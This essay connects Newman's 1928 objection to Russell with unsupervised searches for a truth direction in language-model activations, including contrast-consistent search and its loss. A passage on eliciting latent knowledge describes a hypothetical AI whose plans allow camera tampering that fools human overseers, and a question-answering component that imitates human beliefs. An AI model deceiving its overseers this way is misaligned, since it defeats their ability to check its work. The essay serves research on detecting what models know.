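# Newman's objection and the search for concepts in neural networks by structure alone

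## What does it mean to look for a concept by its structure alone?

Newman's objection is an argument in the philosophy of science that a purely structural description conveys very little about what it describes. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) against Bertrand Russell's view that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Structure here means the pattern in which relations hold among the members of a domain, whatever the members and relations are. Newman argued that in any collection with enough members, one can find relations that form any pattern one likes, so describing only the pattern leaves almost everything else about the collection undetermined.

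A similar difficulty has come up in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Some researchers look for a concept, most often truth, among the numbers that a language model computes. They state a condition the concept should meet, without giving any examples of the concept. But the condition describes a pattern that other things in the network may share.

### Activations, directions and probes

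A language model turns a text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The list of numbers at one layer for a given input is called an activation. Researchers treat this list as the coordinates of a point, so a layer that computes 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, gives every text a position in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on this 32-layer model and uses the activation at the end of each statement, because it contains information from the whole statement.

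Two dimensions are enough for the idea. Suppose that a layer computed only two numbers per text, and that four short texts gave these invented activations:

| Text | Activation | Is the answer right? | Sum of the two numbers | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? Yes | (3, −1) | right | 2 | 4 |
| Is Paris in France? No | (1, −3) | wrong | −2 | 4 |
| Is Dortmund in Greece? Yes | (−3, 1) | wrong | −2 | −4 |
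| Is Dortmund in Greece? No | (−1, 3) | right | 2 | −4 |

Neither number alone separates right answers from wrong ones. The first number, for example, is 3 and −1 for the right answers and 1 and −3 for the wrong ones, so the two groups overlap. The sum of the two numbers does separate them. Up to a constant factor, the sum measures how far each point lies along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). A line used this way is called a direction. Measuring along (1, −1) instead, by taking the first number minus the second, gives 4 for both Paris texts and −4 for both Dortmund texts. The four points therefore carry two features, which are properties of the input that can be read from the activations. Real activations are similar in that a single activation usually has a sizeable component along many directions at once, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*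 (2025).

A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from activations. The linear probe of Poulis and colleagues subtracts the average activation μ from an activation h, multiplies each remaining coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

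The list of weights w is the direction. In the table the averages are already zero, and the weights (1, 1) give each right answer a probability of σ(2), about 0.88, and each wrong answer σ(−2), about 0.12. To train the probe is to find w. A program starts from arbitrary weights, compares the probabilities with the labels people gave the texts (1 for true, 0 for false), and adjusts the weights to make the mismatch as small as it can.

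*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two roles a direction can have. It can separate the space into a region for each value of the feature, as the probe does, or it can be the direction in which one would have to move an activation for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. In the table, (1, 1) has both roles, because the step from the wrong answer to the right one is (2, 2) for both questions. In a real network, these may be different directions.

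A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, treat the claim that a feature is present in the activations and the claim that the model uses it to produce the output as separate, each needing its own evidence. A probe may also succeed because the feature is predictable from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisited four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and tested how well the text alone predicted each feature. Some of the original claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

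The choice of feature also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The two descriptions carry nearly the same information, but the network had laid out only the second along a line. Some features do not lie along a line at all. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example.

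### Why search without labels?

The probe described so far is supervised, meaning that someone has to label examples of the feature it should find. Labelling takes work, and, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, it limits the method to concepts that people have already defined well enough to build a data set for. Labels can also specify a feature less precisely than one would expect. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from the fourth layer on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. When they applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the classifications were almost exactly reversed. The probes had learned a feature that matches truth only in sentences without "not".

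Labelling some negated sentences can repair that fault. A more serious problem arises when people do not know the right label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan it might carry out, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond in place. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but a person watching the footage sees nothing wrong.

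Suppose the designers now train an extra component to answer questions about the diamond, using human answers as labels. At least two different components would do well. One translates the system's own representation of events into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers wherever the human labels are correct, so training on those labels favours neither. Where a label is mistaken, training favours the component that imitates people, because it reproduces the mistake. Adding more labels of the same kind therefore doesn't help, and adding careless ones strengthens the preference for the imitator.

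Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the same worry about ordinary text. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat human errors, and one trained to earn high human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the method that Burns and colleagues propose but accepts the motive for it, which is that there is no ground truth for what a model knows, "as opposed to what we think we know". Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean only the information about the world that a model's weights encode.

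The gap between people and models is already measurable on some tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A language model was right about 80% of the time using its own labels, which a search program had selected for being consistent with one another. The same model did no better with the correct labels. The human labels were therefore a poor guide to what the model could do. The researchers could check this because they had the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues.

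An unsupervised search uses a condition in place of labels. Burns and colleagues chose a condition based on negation. If "Yes" is the right answer to a question, then "No" is the wrong one, so whatever represents truth in the network should take opposite values on the two. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses contrast pairs, each made of two versions of one text that end in opposite answers. It trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to the two halves of each pair.

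The table illustrates how this could work without the column that says which answers are right. The difference between the two numbers fails the condition because it is 4 for both Paris texts. The sum meets it, since it is 2 for one text in each pair and −2 for the other. No other line through the origin of this plane gives exactly opposite scores within the pairs. Opposite scores add up to zero, and since the two Paris activations add up to (4, −4) and the two Dortmund activations to (−4, 4), only equal weights give both totals a score of zero. The condition therefore picks out the line that measures truth without anyone having to say which answers are true.

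The search has not settled which end of the line means true and which means false. The weights (−1, −1) fit just as well, but with them the probe labels every right answer wrong. Burns and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by scoring the probe both ways and keeping the better result. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 study, extracts a truth axis from the differences between true and false versions of statements, and it too fixes the axis without labels only up to its sign. A single reliable example would remove this ambiguity, and researchers usually count a feature as identifiable (uniquely fixed by the data and the assumptions) even when its sign is open.

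The example's small size is a bigger reason for caution. Two questions and two dimensions leave hardly any room for a competitor. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions from most of their data sets, in spaces with far more dimensions.

### Structure, isomorphism and realizers

Newman's paper provides terms for asking what such a condition can determine. Newman explains when two systems have the same structure, but does not define structure outright. A set of objects with a relation R has the same structure as a set with a relation S if their members can be matched one to one so that two members of the first set stand in R exactly when their partners in the second stand in S. Such a matching is now called an isomorphism.

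Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. We can map the group with a dot for each person and a line between any two people who are acquainted. The map has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance. In a footnote, Newman takes a group of four in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other two are acquainted. The map of this group is a ring of four dots.

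The statement "acquaintance among the four people forms a ring" names a relation, so anyone can test it by asking who knows whom, and it might well be false. The statement "some relation among the four people forms a ring" is a purely structural specification, because it specifies only that a relation with a certain pattern exists, not which relation it is. Anything that satisfies a specification is a realizer of it. Acquaintance is one realizer here. If the four are sitting one to each side of a square table, in an order unrelated to who knows whom, then "sits next to, round the corner" is another. Newman took Russell to be committed to a purely structural statement about the whole physical world, and objected that we learn almost nothing from such a statement.

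Philosophers have a standard way of turning a statement that names something into one that does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) sets it out for scientific theories. Write the theory as Π(O, T), where O stands for its terms for observable things and T for its theoretical terms, such as "electron". Then put a variable in place of each theoretical term and say that something fits:

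∃t Π(O, t)

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It keeps the observational vocabulary and states only that there are some things, properties or relations connected to the observations, and to each other, in the way the theory describes.

The same step turns a fact about truth into the condition behind an unsupervised search. Begin with "In every contrast pair, truth holds of exactly one half." Replace "truth" with a variable, and write xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ for the "Yes" and "No" halves of pair number i:

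∃F such that, for every pair i, F holds of xᵢ⁺ if and only if F does not hold of xᵢ⁻

Logicians count a property as a one-place relation, so this specification has the form that Newman attacked, the claim that there is a relation with a certain pattern. It no longer contains the word "truth". If a network encodes truth, then truth is a realizer of the specification. Any other feature that flips between the halves of every pair is also a realizer, and so a rival of truth.

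The search resembles Newman's case in logical form, but the likeness is incomplete. Newman was writing about physics, and he took Russell to allow that we know nothing about the relation R except that it exists. In the search, we also know which texts are paired, because someone built the contrast pairs. This knowledge is similar to the observational terms that a Ramsey sentence keeps. F must also be a division of the texts that a linear probe can read from the activations. Both constraints reduce the number of candidates, so Newman's argument alone does not show that the search must fail.

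Burns and colleagues expected that few features of a language model besides truth would satisfy the consistency conditions, but Farquhar and colleagues reply that arbitrary features satisfy them. We therefore need to ask how many features of a network fit a specification of this kind, and what we would have to add to it so that only one fits.

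## What did Newman show, and how have structuralists answered?

Newman showed that if any relation at all may satisfy a purely structural description, every collection with enough members contains a relation that does, and usually a great many. He reached this result while examining Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that all our knowledge of the unperceived world is a description of this kind.

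### Russell's claim

Russell began with percepts, such as a note we hear or a colour we see, which each of us knows directly. Physics also deals with things that nobody perceives, and Russell assumed that these exist and that some of them cause our percepts. To infer what the causes are like, he used the rule that different percepts have different stimuli, so someone who hears two sounds at once must be receiving two physically different stimuli. By this rule, the stimuli behind notes of different pitches form a series, ordered by some character that corresponds to pitch. We can infer that the order exists, but not what the ordering character is like in itself. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, traces the inference to an assumption that stimuli and percepts correspond roughly one to one, so that relations among the percepts mirror relations among the stimuli.

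Russell concluded that we can infer only the structure of the physical world from perception. Newman compared this to what one could tell a blind person about a picture. He found the view attractive at first because it gives a clear meaning to questions about things too small to perceive, such as whether matter consists of atoms. On his analysis, a system consists of atoms if we can best describe it in two stages, as we can describe the London Underground by giving a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a dot. Whether matter has this property is a question about structure alone, but Newman insisted that evidence has to answer it. He objected that on Russell's view the answer would be "yes" whatever the evidence.

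### The argument

Newman read Russell as claiming that everything we know about the unperceived world has the form "there is a relation R with respect to which the world has the structure W." He replied with a four-step proof that such a statement is true of any collection with the right number of members.

1. Draw a map that has the structure W, using dots and lines between some of the dots.
2. Match the objects in the collection with the dots, one to one. This is possible whenever there are as many objects as dots.
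3. Define a relation R among the objects: two objects stand in R exactly when a line joins their dots.
4. Under this definition the matching is an isomorphism, so the objects have the structure W with respect to R.

Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), describes step 3 as pushing a relation forward from one collection to another. If S is the relation on the map and f(x) is the object matched with the dot x, then

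R = {(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) ∈ S}

The construction works whatever the objects are. If there are more objects than dots, it produces the pattern within part of the collection.

Take the ring of four people from Newman's footnote, and replace the people with a spoon, a candle, a stamp and a key. We can place the objects on the four dots of the map in any order, and three different relations result:

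| Order round the ring | Pairs that stand in R | Pairs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| spoon, candle, stamp, key | spoon–candle, candle–stamp, stamp–key, key–spoon | spoon–stamp, candle–key |
| spoon, stamp, candle, key | spoon–stamp, stamp–candle, candle–key, key–spoon | spoon–candle, stamp–key |
| spoon, candle, key, stamp | spoon–candle, candle–key, key–stamp, stamp–spoon | spoon–key, candle–stamp |

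There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match four objects with four dots. Each relation in the table comes from eight of these matchings, because we can start at any of the four dots and go round in either direction, so there are 24/8 = 3 relations. The number of possible rings rises quickly with the size of the collection, and ten objects can form a ring in 181,440 ways.

The example also lets us measure how little a purely structural statement conveys. Four objects make six pairs, and a mutual relation such as acquaintance either holds or fails for each pair, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possibilities. Only three of these are rings, so learning that acquaintance among four people forms a ring rules out the other 61. But all three ring relations exist among any four objects, so learning that *some* relation among them forms a ring rules out none of the 64 possibilities and establishes only that there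 are four objects.

Newman's result implies that the statement is trivial, because a realizer always exists, and that it does not single out a relation, because several realizers exist. Newman mainly pressed the charge of triviality. Votsis quotes the philosopher James Ladyman, for whom the basic problem is the failure to pick out any one relation. A reply can solve the first problem without solving the second. "Some relation that people can observe forms a ring among these four" might well be false, so it is not trivial, yet both acquaintance and the seating order at a table could make it true. Someone looking for a particular relation, or a particular feature of a network, needs to solve both problems.

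Specifying which objects we are talking about does not answer Newman's objection. Russell noticed that the axioms of geometry hold of sets of numbers as well as of physical space, and observation can decide between the two because only physical space is connected with our percepts. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, a version of a 1985 article, stress that Newman's difficulty remains after the objects have been chosen. In the table above, for example, all three rows concern the same spoon, candle, stamp and key.

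### Can Russell exclude the unwanted relations?

Newman considered three ways out. One was for Russell to name the relation. In Russell's book, events that lie close together on the map of the world are "causally continuous" with each other, so R might be causal continuity. Newman replied that if "causally continuous" just means "standing in whatever relation has the structure W", the name adds nothing. If it means more, and we know that it applies, then we know something about the unperceived world besides its structure.

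Russell could also object that the relations in the table are not real, since a list of pairs is not a way of being related. Newman made this objection precise by calling a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the objects it does hold between. He then showed that real relations are just as easy to find. Let four events have the names a, α, β and γ, and take the relation that links a to each of the other three and links no other pair. As a list, it is fictitious. But the same pairs also satisfy the description "their names come from different alphabets", which is a property beyond the list. The names come from a structure that Russell claims to know, because the map of that structure has a distinguishable dot for each event, and each event can take the name of its dot. Demopoulos and Friedman generalize the method by showing that, for any list of pairs, one can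 find a real relation with the same pattern on some other collection, then use a matching between the two collections to carry that relation over to the original objects.

Physicists are hardly looking for a relation between the alphabets of names, so a defender of Russell may try to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman thought this hopeless. To compare two relations for importance, we would need to know something about them, but Russell allows us to know only the pattern in which they hold, which is the same for both. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd.

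Newman also set a condition for any later attempt to favour some class of relations. Even if we could mark off the important relations, we would need evidence that they do not generate every possible structure. If the favoured class contains a relation for every structure, then "an important relation has the structure W" is as empty as before. Newman remarked that we would expect the class to be this rich for collections whose objects we know well.

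Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation among unperceived events, which he called causal proximity. Events stand in this relation when they overlap or happen near each other in space and time. Russell could then say that we know the structure of the world with regard to this relation, and the claim would no longer be trivial. But once we allow one exception, it is hard to explain why we could not know other non-structural facts directly as well.

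### Russell's concession

In a letter to Newman on 24 April 1928, Russell admitted that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. He explained that he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that unperceived events are continuous in space and time with percepts, and that a relation he called co-punctuality could hold between the two. Several events are co-punctual when they all share a region. Since co-punctuality can also hold among percepts, he regarded it as something we perceive. *Logic, Topology and Physics* (Grattan-Guinness, 2012) prints the letter with the rest of their exchange.

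Russell accepted Newman's remedy, a definite relation that we know from experience. Grattan-Guinness reports that Russell never published a reply, but a passage in his *Human Knowledge* (1948) takes the same position without mentioning Newman. Russell argues there that a statement about the geometry of space-time has empirical content only if the relation that orders events comes from experience. He proposes contiguity or "compresence", the relation between two parts of one experience that occur together. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends him by arguing that Newman exposed an ambiguity in *The Analysis of Matter* that Russell could already resolve, because he held that we perceive some relations.

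Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks that Russell conceded much less. Russell remarks in passing in the letter that a claim about the number of things in the world is not quite trivial if that number is finite, and Landini believes he meant "not finite". Russell's construction of points in space requires a well-ordering of events, an arrangement in which every group has a first member. Finitely many events can be well-ordered in only one pattern, but infinitely many can be well-ordered in many, so their number alone would not determine the structure. Landini acknowledges that the typed letter shows no trace of a missing word, although Russell corrected its spelling by hand. Even if Russell did mean "not finite", he would not escape Newman's objection. We can well-order the whole numbers in their usual sequence, or put 0 after all the others, which gives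 a different pattern. Both orderings exist, so it is still trivial to say only that some relation orders the numbers in one of these patterns.

### The modern form of the objection

Newman's paper attracted little attention until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it. By then, the target had changed from Russell's theory of perception to structural realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many realists and antirealists consider structural realism the most defensible form of scientific realism. Its supporters often cite Augustin Fresnel's nineteenth-century theory, which described light as a disturbance in an ether. The ether does not exist, yet Fresnel's equations survived in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory. John Worrall argued in 1989 that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure, and that we should therefore believe only the structural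 claims of our theories.

Worrall and others express this structural content by the theory's Ramsey sentence, with its variables in place of theoretical terms. Ketland gives an example about time. A realist might hold that the instants of time, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers ordered by "less than". The Ramsey sentence keeps neither "instant" nor "before":

There is a set T of things, and a relation B on T, such that (T, B) has the same structure as the real numbers ordered by <.

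By Newman's argument, this is true if the world contains at least as many things of any kind as there are real numbers, even if time is not continuous or does not exist.

The example has no observational terms. Most theories do, and their Ramsey sentences have real content because they have the same observable consequences as the theories themselves. Demopoulos and Friedman argued that a Ramsey sentence has almost no other content. They wrote that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, then the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows by logic and set theory, provided that there are the right number of things. Structural realism would then reduce to the empiricist position it was meant to improve on, which is to accept a theory's observable consequences and stay neutral about the rest.

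Ketland's theorem makes the relationship exact. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with relations among them, that makes the theory's sentences true. Ketland divides the objects into observable and unobservable ones and proves that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

- The observable part of the model is isomorphic to the observable part of the real world.
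- The unobservable part of the model has as many objects as there really are unobservable objects.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, the required relations exist in the real world, so the real world with those relations is such a model. To prove the converse, we start with a model that meets both conditions. We match its observable objects with the real ones by the isomorphism, match its unobservable objects with the real ones in any way, and carry the model's relations across as in Newman's third step. The resulting relations in the real world satisfy the theory, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

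An invented example illustrates the theorem. A wall has three lamps, two lit and one dark. According to a theory, a wire connects each lamp to its own hidden switch, and a lamp is lit exactly when its switch is on. The theory's Ramsey sentence states only that some relation pairs each lamp with its own hidden object, and that some property belongs to the objects paired with lit lamps but not to the one paired with the dark lamp. Three specks of dust inside the wall are enough to make this true. The relation can pair them with the lamps in any order, and the property can be that of being one of the two specks paired with lit lamps. The same method works whichever lamps are lit. The Ramsey sentence therefore requires three hidden objects, but they need not be switches or be wired to the lamps.

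Ketland's result also corrects Demopoulos and Friedman on a technical point. Their requirement that all of a theory's observational consequences be true is slightly too weak. Ketland's counterexample is a theory in which statements about the whole numbers stand in for observations. Its purely arithmetical consequences are all true. But using an extra term, it also proves of each number in turn that the number lacks a certain property, and proves that some number has it. No interpretation of the extra term over the ordinary numbers can make all of this true, so the theory's Ramsey sentence is false. The correct requirement is that a theory be empirically adequate, meaning that the observations as a whole fit inside one of its models. In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland concludes that this form of structural realism differs from constructive empiricism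 only by a claim about the number of things. Constructive empiricism is Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims only at empirically adequate theories.

Most replies to Newman change one of two choices in the theorem's set-up: they either allow fewer relations or let some of the vocabulary keep its meaning. The first choice is to let the variables range over all relations, including arbitrary lists. The second is to replace "mixed" terms, which connect observable things with hidden ones, as well as terms for hidden relations. Ketland makes this second choice provisionally, because he had found no discussion of it. In the example, "a wire connects" is a mixed term. If it keeps its meaning, the specks of dust no longer qualify, because no wires run to them, and opening the wall could prove the sentence false. The sentence would still leave open which property the switches of the lit lamps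 share, which could be that they are on or that they are red.

### Natural and founded relations

The most direct remedy is to restrict the variables to natural relations. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished natural properties, which are fundamental and mark real similarities, from gerrymandered ones such as "is a spoon or was posted on a Tuesday". If only natural relations count, the statement that some relation among the spoon, the candle, the stamp and the key forms a ring may be false, because perhaps no natural relation does. This removes the triviality as long as Newman's demand is met and there are patterns that no natural relation produces.

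The idea is older than Lewis. Demopoulos and Friedman describe how Rudolf Carnap ran into Newman's difficulty independently, in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). Carnap wanted to define every scientific concept from a single basic relation between experiences, the recollection that one is similar to another. He then hoped to define even this relation by its structure, as *the* relation with a certain pattern. But he saw that no pattern has a unique owner. Shuffle the experiences among themselves, let the relation follow the shuffle, and the result is generally a different relation with the same structure. He therefore added a condition: the relation must be "founded", by which he meant, roughly, that it is natural and that we can experience it. His definition became

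Rs = the relation R such that R is founded and R has the pattern Γ

Carnap suggested that foundedness might count as a basic concept of logic, which would keep the definition purely structural. Demopoulos and Friedman call this absurd, and they seem right. Logic applies to any objects, and we can't use logic alone to determine which relations we can experience. Foundedness is the "importance" that Newman had refused to treat as a basic quality. The definition also needs exactly one founded relation with the pattern Γ, and requiring foundedness can't guarantee this, because whether there is only one depends on the facts.

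Naturalness, too, adds something non-structural, which structural realists have difficulty justifying. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, sets out two demands on any reply. It must not rely on the kind of claim that scientific revolutions have tended to overturn, since structural realists retreated to structure to avoid such claims, and it must not draw on the theoretical meanings that the Ramsey sentence removed. An appeal to naturalness has trouble with both. Scientists once took being green and being hot for natural properties, but each turned out to be a disjunction of several physical conditions. Stathis Psillos adds that we cannot tell from the structure alone which of the relations that have it are natural, because we would already have to know the relations.

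These demands apply to someone who claims to know nothing but structure. A researcher who wants to find a feature in a network makes no such claim, and may use any assumption about the form of features that the evidence supports. The debate shows that the researcher would be relying on this assumption, not structure alone, to identify the feature, so the assumption needs evidence of its own. It also has to exclude every rival, because two natural relations can share a pattern just as two arbitrary ones can.

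### Laws and necessity

Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, considered restricting the variables to natural, intrinsic, qualitative or causal properties, but preferred a different remedy. Theories describe which things have which properties, and also that some properties depend on others or go together as a matter of law. Melia and Saatsi proposed keeping this information in the Ramsey sentence with modal operators, expressions such as "it is physically necessary that".

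Suppose that a theory explains why certain bars attract iron filings by a hidden property that all and only those bars have. If I means "attracts filings", the ordinary Ramsey sentence is

∃X ∀x (Xx ↔ Ix)

and a complete list of the bars that in fact attract filings provides the property X. The amended sentence has an operator L for physical necessity:

∃X L ∀x (Xx ↔ Ix)

Being on the list no longer qualifies, because the list matches the bars that attract filings by accident, not by law. If a different bar had attracted filings, it would not have been on the list.

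Critics answer that the operator excludes only simple lists. For every physically possible situation, we can list the bars that would attract filings in that situation, and then define a single property, "being on the list for whatever situation obtains". This property matches I in every possible situation and satisfies the amended sentence, although it is as arbitrary as the original list. Excluding it requires restricting X to natural properties, the remedy that Melia and Saatsi had rejected. The objection seems sound. An operator governs how a property behaves across possible situations, but if the variable ranges over every such pattern of behaviour, Newman's construction can be repeated for each situation.

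The proposal also adds non-structural content, because L keeps its meaning while the theoretical terms lose theirs. Smithson doubts that structural realists are entitled to this content. Physicists once believed that Newton's law of gravitation held for any two bodies and that space and time were independent of each other, but relativity overturned both beliefs. Claims about what is necessary have thus fared no better than claims about the nature of things. The bare Ramsey sentence also does not show where the operators belong. We normally need to know which properties we are considering to decide that they go together by law and not by accident. This is a serious obstacle in physics. With a neural network, researchers can change an activation and observe what follows, which gives them evidence about dependence that does not come from a prior interpretation.

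### The reason for believing in the relations

Smithson's own solution starts from why structural realists believe in hidden relations. Fresnel's theory predicted that the shadow of a small disk would have a bright spot at its centre, and it does. According to the no-miracles argument, this success would be a miracle unless hidden relations with roughly the structure the theory describes had produced the spot. Arbitrary lists of pairs play no part in producing it. The structural realist can therefore claim that some hidden relations have the structure S and that the no-miracles argument gives evidence that those relations hold.

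Smithson writes the second claim into the Ramsey sentence with a predicate N, which means that the no-miracles argument directly supports the fact in question. If a variable replaces N, the sentence states only that the hidden facts have *some* further property, and it is trivial again. Smithson acknowledges that N goes beyond structure, but replies that structural realists were committed to it from the start. Keeping N's meaning fixed avoids triviality, but it does not pick out one relation. If two different hidden relations would explain the bright spot equally well, the argument supports both equally.

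Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, likewise complains that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation in science. But appealing to observation doesn't answer the objection, which concerns what a Ramsey sentence adds about unobservable things once the observations are in place. Observation does give the sentence content, and Ketland's theorem allows for all of that content.

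### Is triviality harmless?

Votsis accepts Newman's theorem but denies that it damages structuralism. We can calculate, without looking at the world, that heaps of 133 and 123 objects contain 256 objects in total, but we still learn something about those objects when we count them all and get 256. In the same way, Votsis argues, set theory guarantees that any collection of the right size can have any structure, but only scientific investigation reveals which structure the relations between observable things have. We then infer that the relations between their unobservable causes have the same structure.

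The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. Arithmetic gives one total for the two heaps, which could be checked by counting. But set theory gives every structure that the number of objects permits, so no investigation could refute the bare statement that the world has the structure W under some relation. On Votsis's own account, the scientist's claim is informative because of its connection with definite relations between observable things, together with Russell's assumption that causes mirror their effects. That assumption serves its purpose only if the relation between a stimulus and its percept is more than an arbitrary pairing. The reply therefore depends on a mixed relation that keeps its meaning, and such a relation is not purely structural.

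Votsis concedes the point about uniqueness. Suppose we paint a line on the ground between every two people who are acquainted. "Is acquainted with" and "has a painted line to" then hold of exactly the same pairs, and no description of the pattern, even one that names the people, can distinguish them. Votsis follows the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we can settle what a theory's terms refer to only relative to some background theory, whose own terms raise the same question. Observation and structure can rule out some unintended interpretations but never all of them, and Votsis thinks realists can accept this.

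A physicist can perhaps tolerate not knowing which of two interpretations of a theory is right. If they agree on the whole structure and on every observation, choosing the wrong one will not make any prediction wrong. But the choice has practical consequences for someone who wants to know whether a language model represents a statement as true, because a truth feature and a rival may agree on every text used in the search and differ on a text that matters later.

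### Two readings of the objection

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that the dispute treats two accounts of structural knowledge as one. On the first, we replace every non-logical term in a theory with a variable and claim only that something satisfies the result. Newman's argument then succeeds, because we know only how many objects there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism, so we know how the relations hold among the objects but not which objects they are. Such knowledge is far from trivial, he argues, and Newman's objection is merely a restatement of what structural realists believe.

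The four objects illustrate the difference. Suppose there is one definite relation among the spoon, the candle, the stamp and the key, and we learn that it forms a ring. This rules out 61 of the 64 possible relations, even if we don't know which object sits next to which. If we also learn the order round the ring, we can still place the objects on an unlabelled map in eight ways, which differ only in starting point and direction. This ambiguity is harmless, much like the open choice of which end of a truth direction means "true".

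The informative account needs the definite relation, however. Newman had already written in his article that the only important statements about structure concern the structure set up by a given, definite relation. Lutz's distinction thus shows where the non-structural element enters. We don't have to be able to describe the relation, but something must determine which relation our claim is about, or the claim is again only that some relation fits. In contrast-consistent search, the pairing of the texts is definite in this sense, but the feature researchers are looking for is not.

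## Which features satisfy contrast-consistent search?

A great many features satisfy contrast-consistent search. For any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe meets the method's condition perfectly. Probes are usually linear in practice, but a linear probe can still meet the condition for almost every sorting when the training sample is small compared with the number of dimensions.

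### The method step by step

Burns and colleagues start with a set of questions, each with two possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", or "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

1. Write each question qᵢ as a contrast pair, with "Yes" at the end of one text (xᵢ⁺) and "No" at the end of the other (xᵢ⁻).
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activation at the last word of each.
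3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text. This step is centring.
4. Pass each centred activation h through a linear probe, p = σ(w · h + b), where b is a single number added to the score.
5. Adjust w and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible.

One half of each pair is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe that detected only the last word would give opposite answers in every pair. To prevent this, centring gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average activation, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart by their last word. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but report that this matters less.

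The loss for each pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss penalizes a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss is not enough alone either, since it would be zero for a probe that output 0 for everything.

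Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" half of a pair and 0.2 to the "No" half. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The uninformative answer of 0.5 to both halves would give a total loss of 0.25.

To answer a question, the method averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃(q) = [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] / 2

In the example the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when the "Yes" half gets the higher probability, so the method compares the two texts and does not need to judge either one alone. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, both halves look false, but the answer is still "Yes". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) gives a real case in which the points where a trained probe outputs 0.5 do not cleanly separate true texts from false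 ones.

### Which end of the direction means "true"?

The loss does not settle this, just as the condition did not in the earlier example about Paris and Dortmund. If we reverse the signs of w and b, every probability p becomes 1 − p. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 then has 0.1 and 0.9, but its loss is still 0.01. Burns and colleagues score the probe both ways, which requires knowing the right answers.

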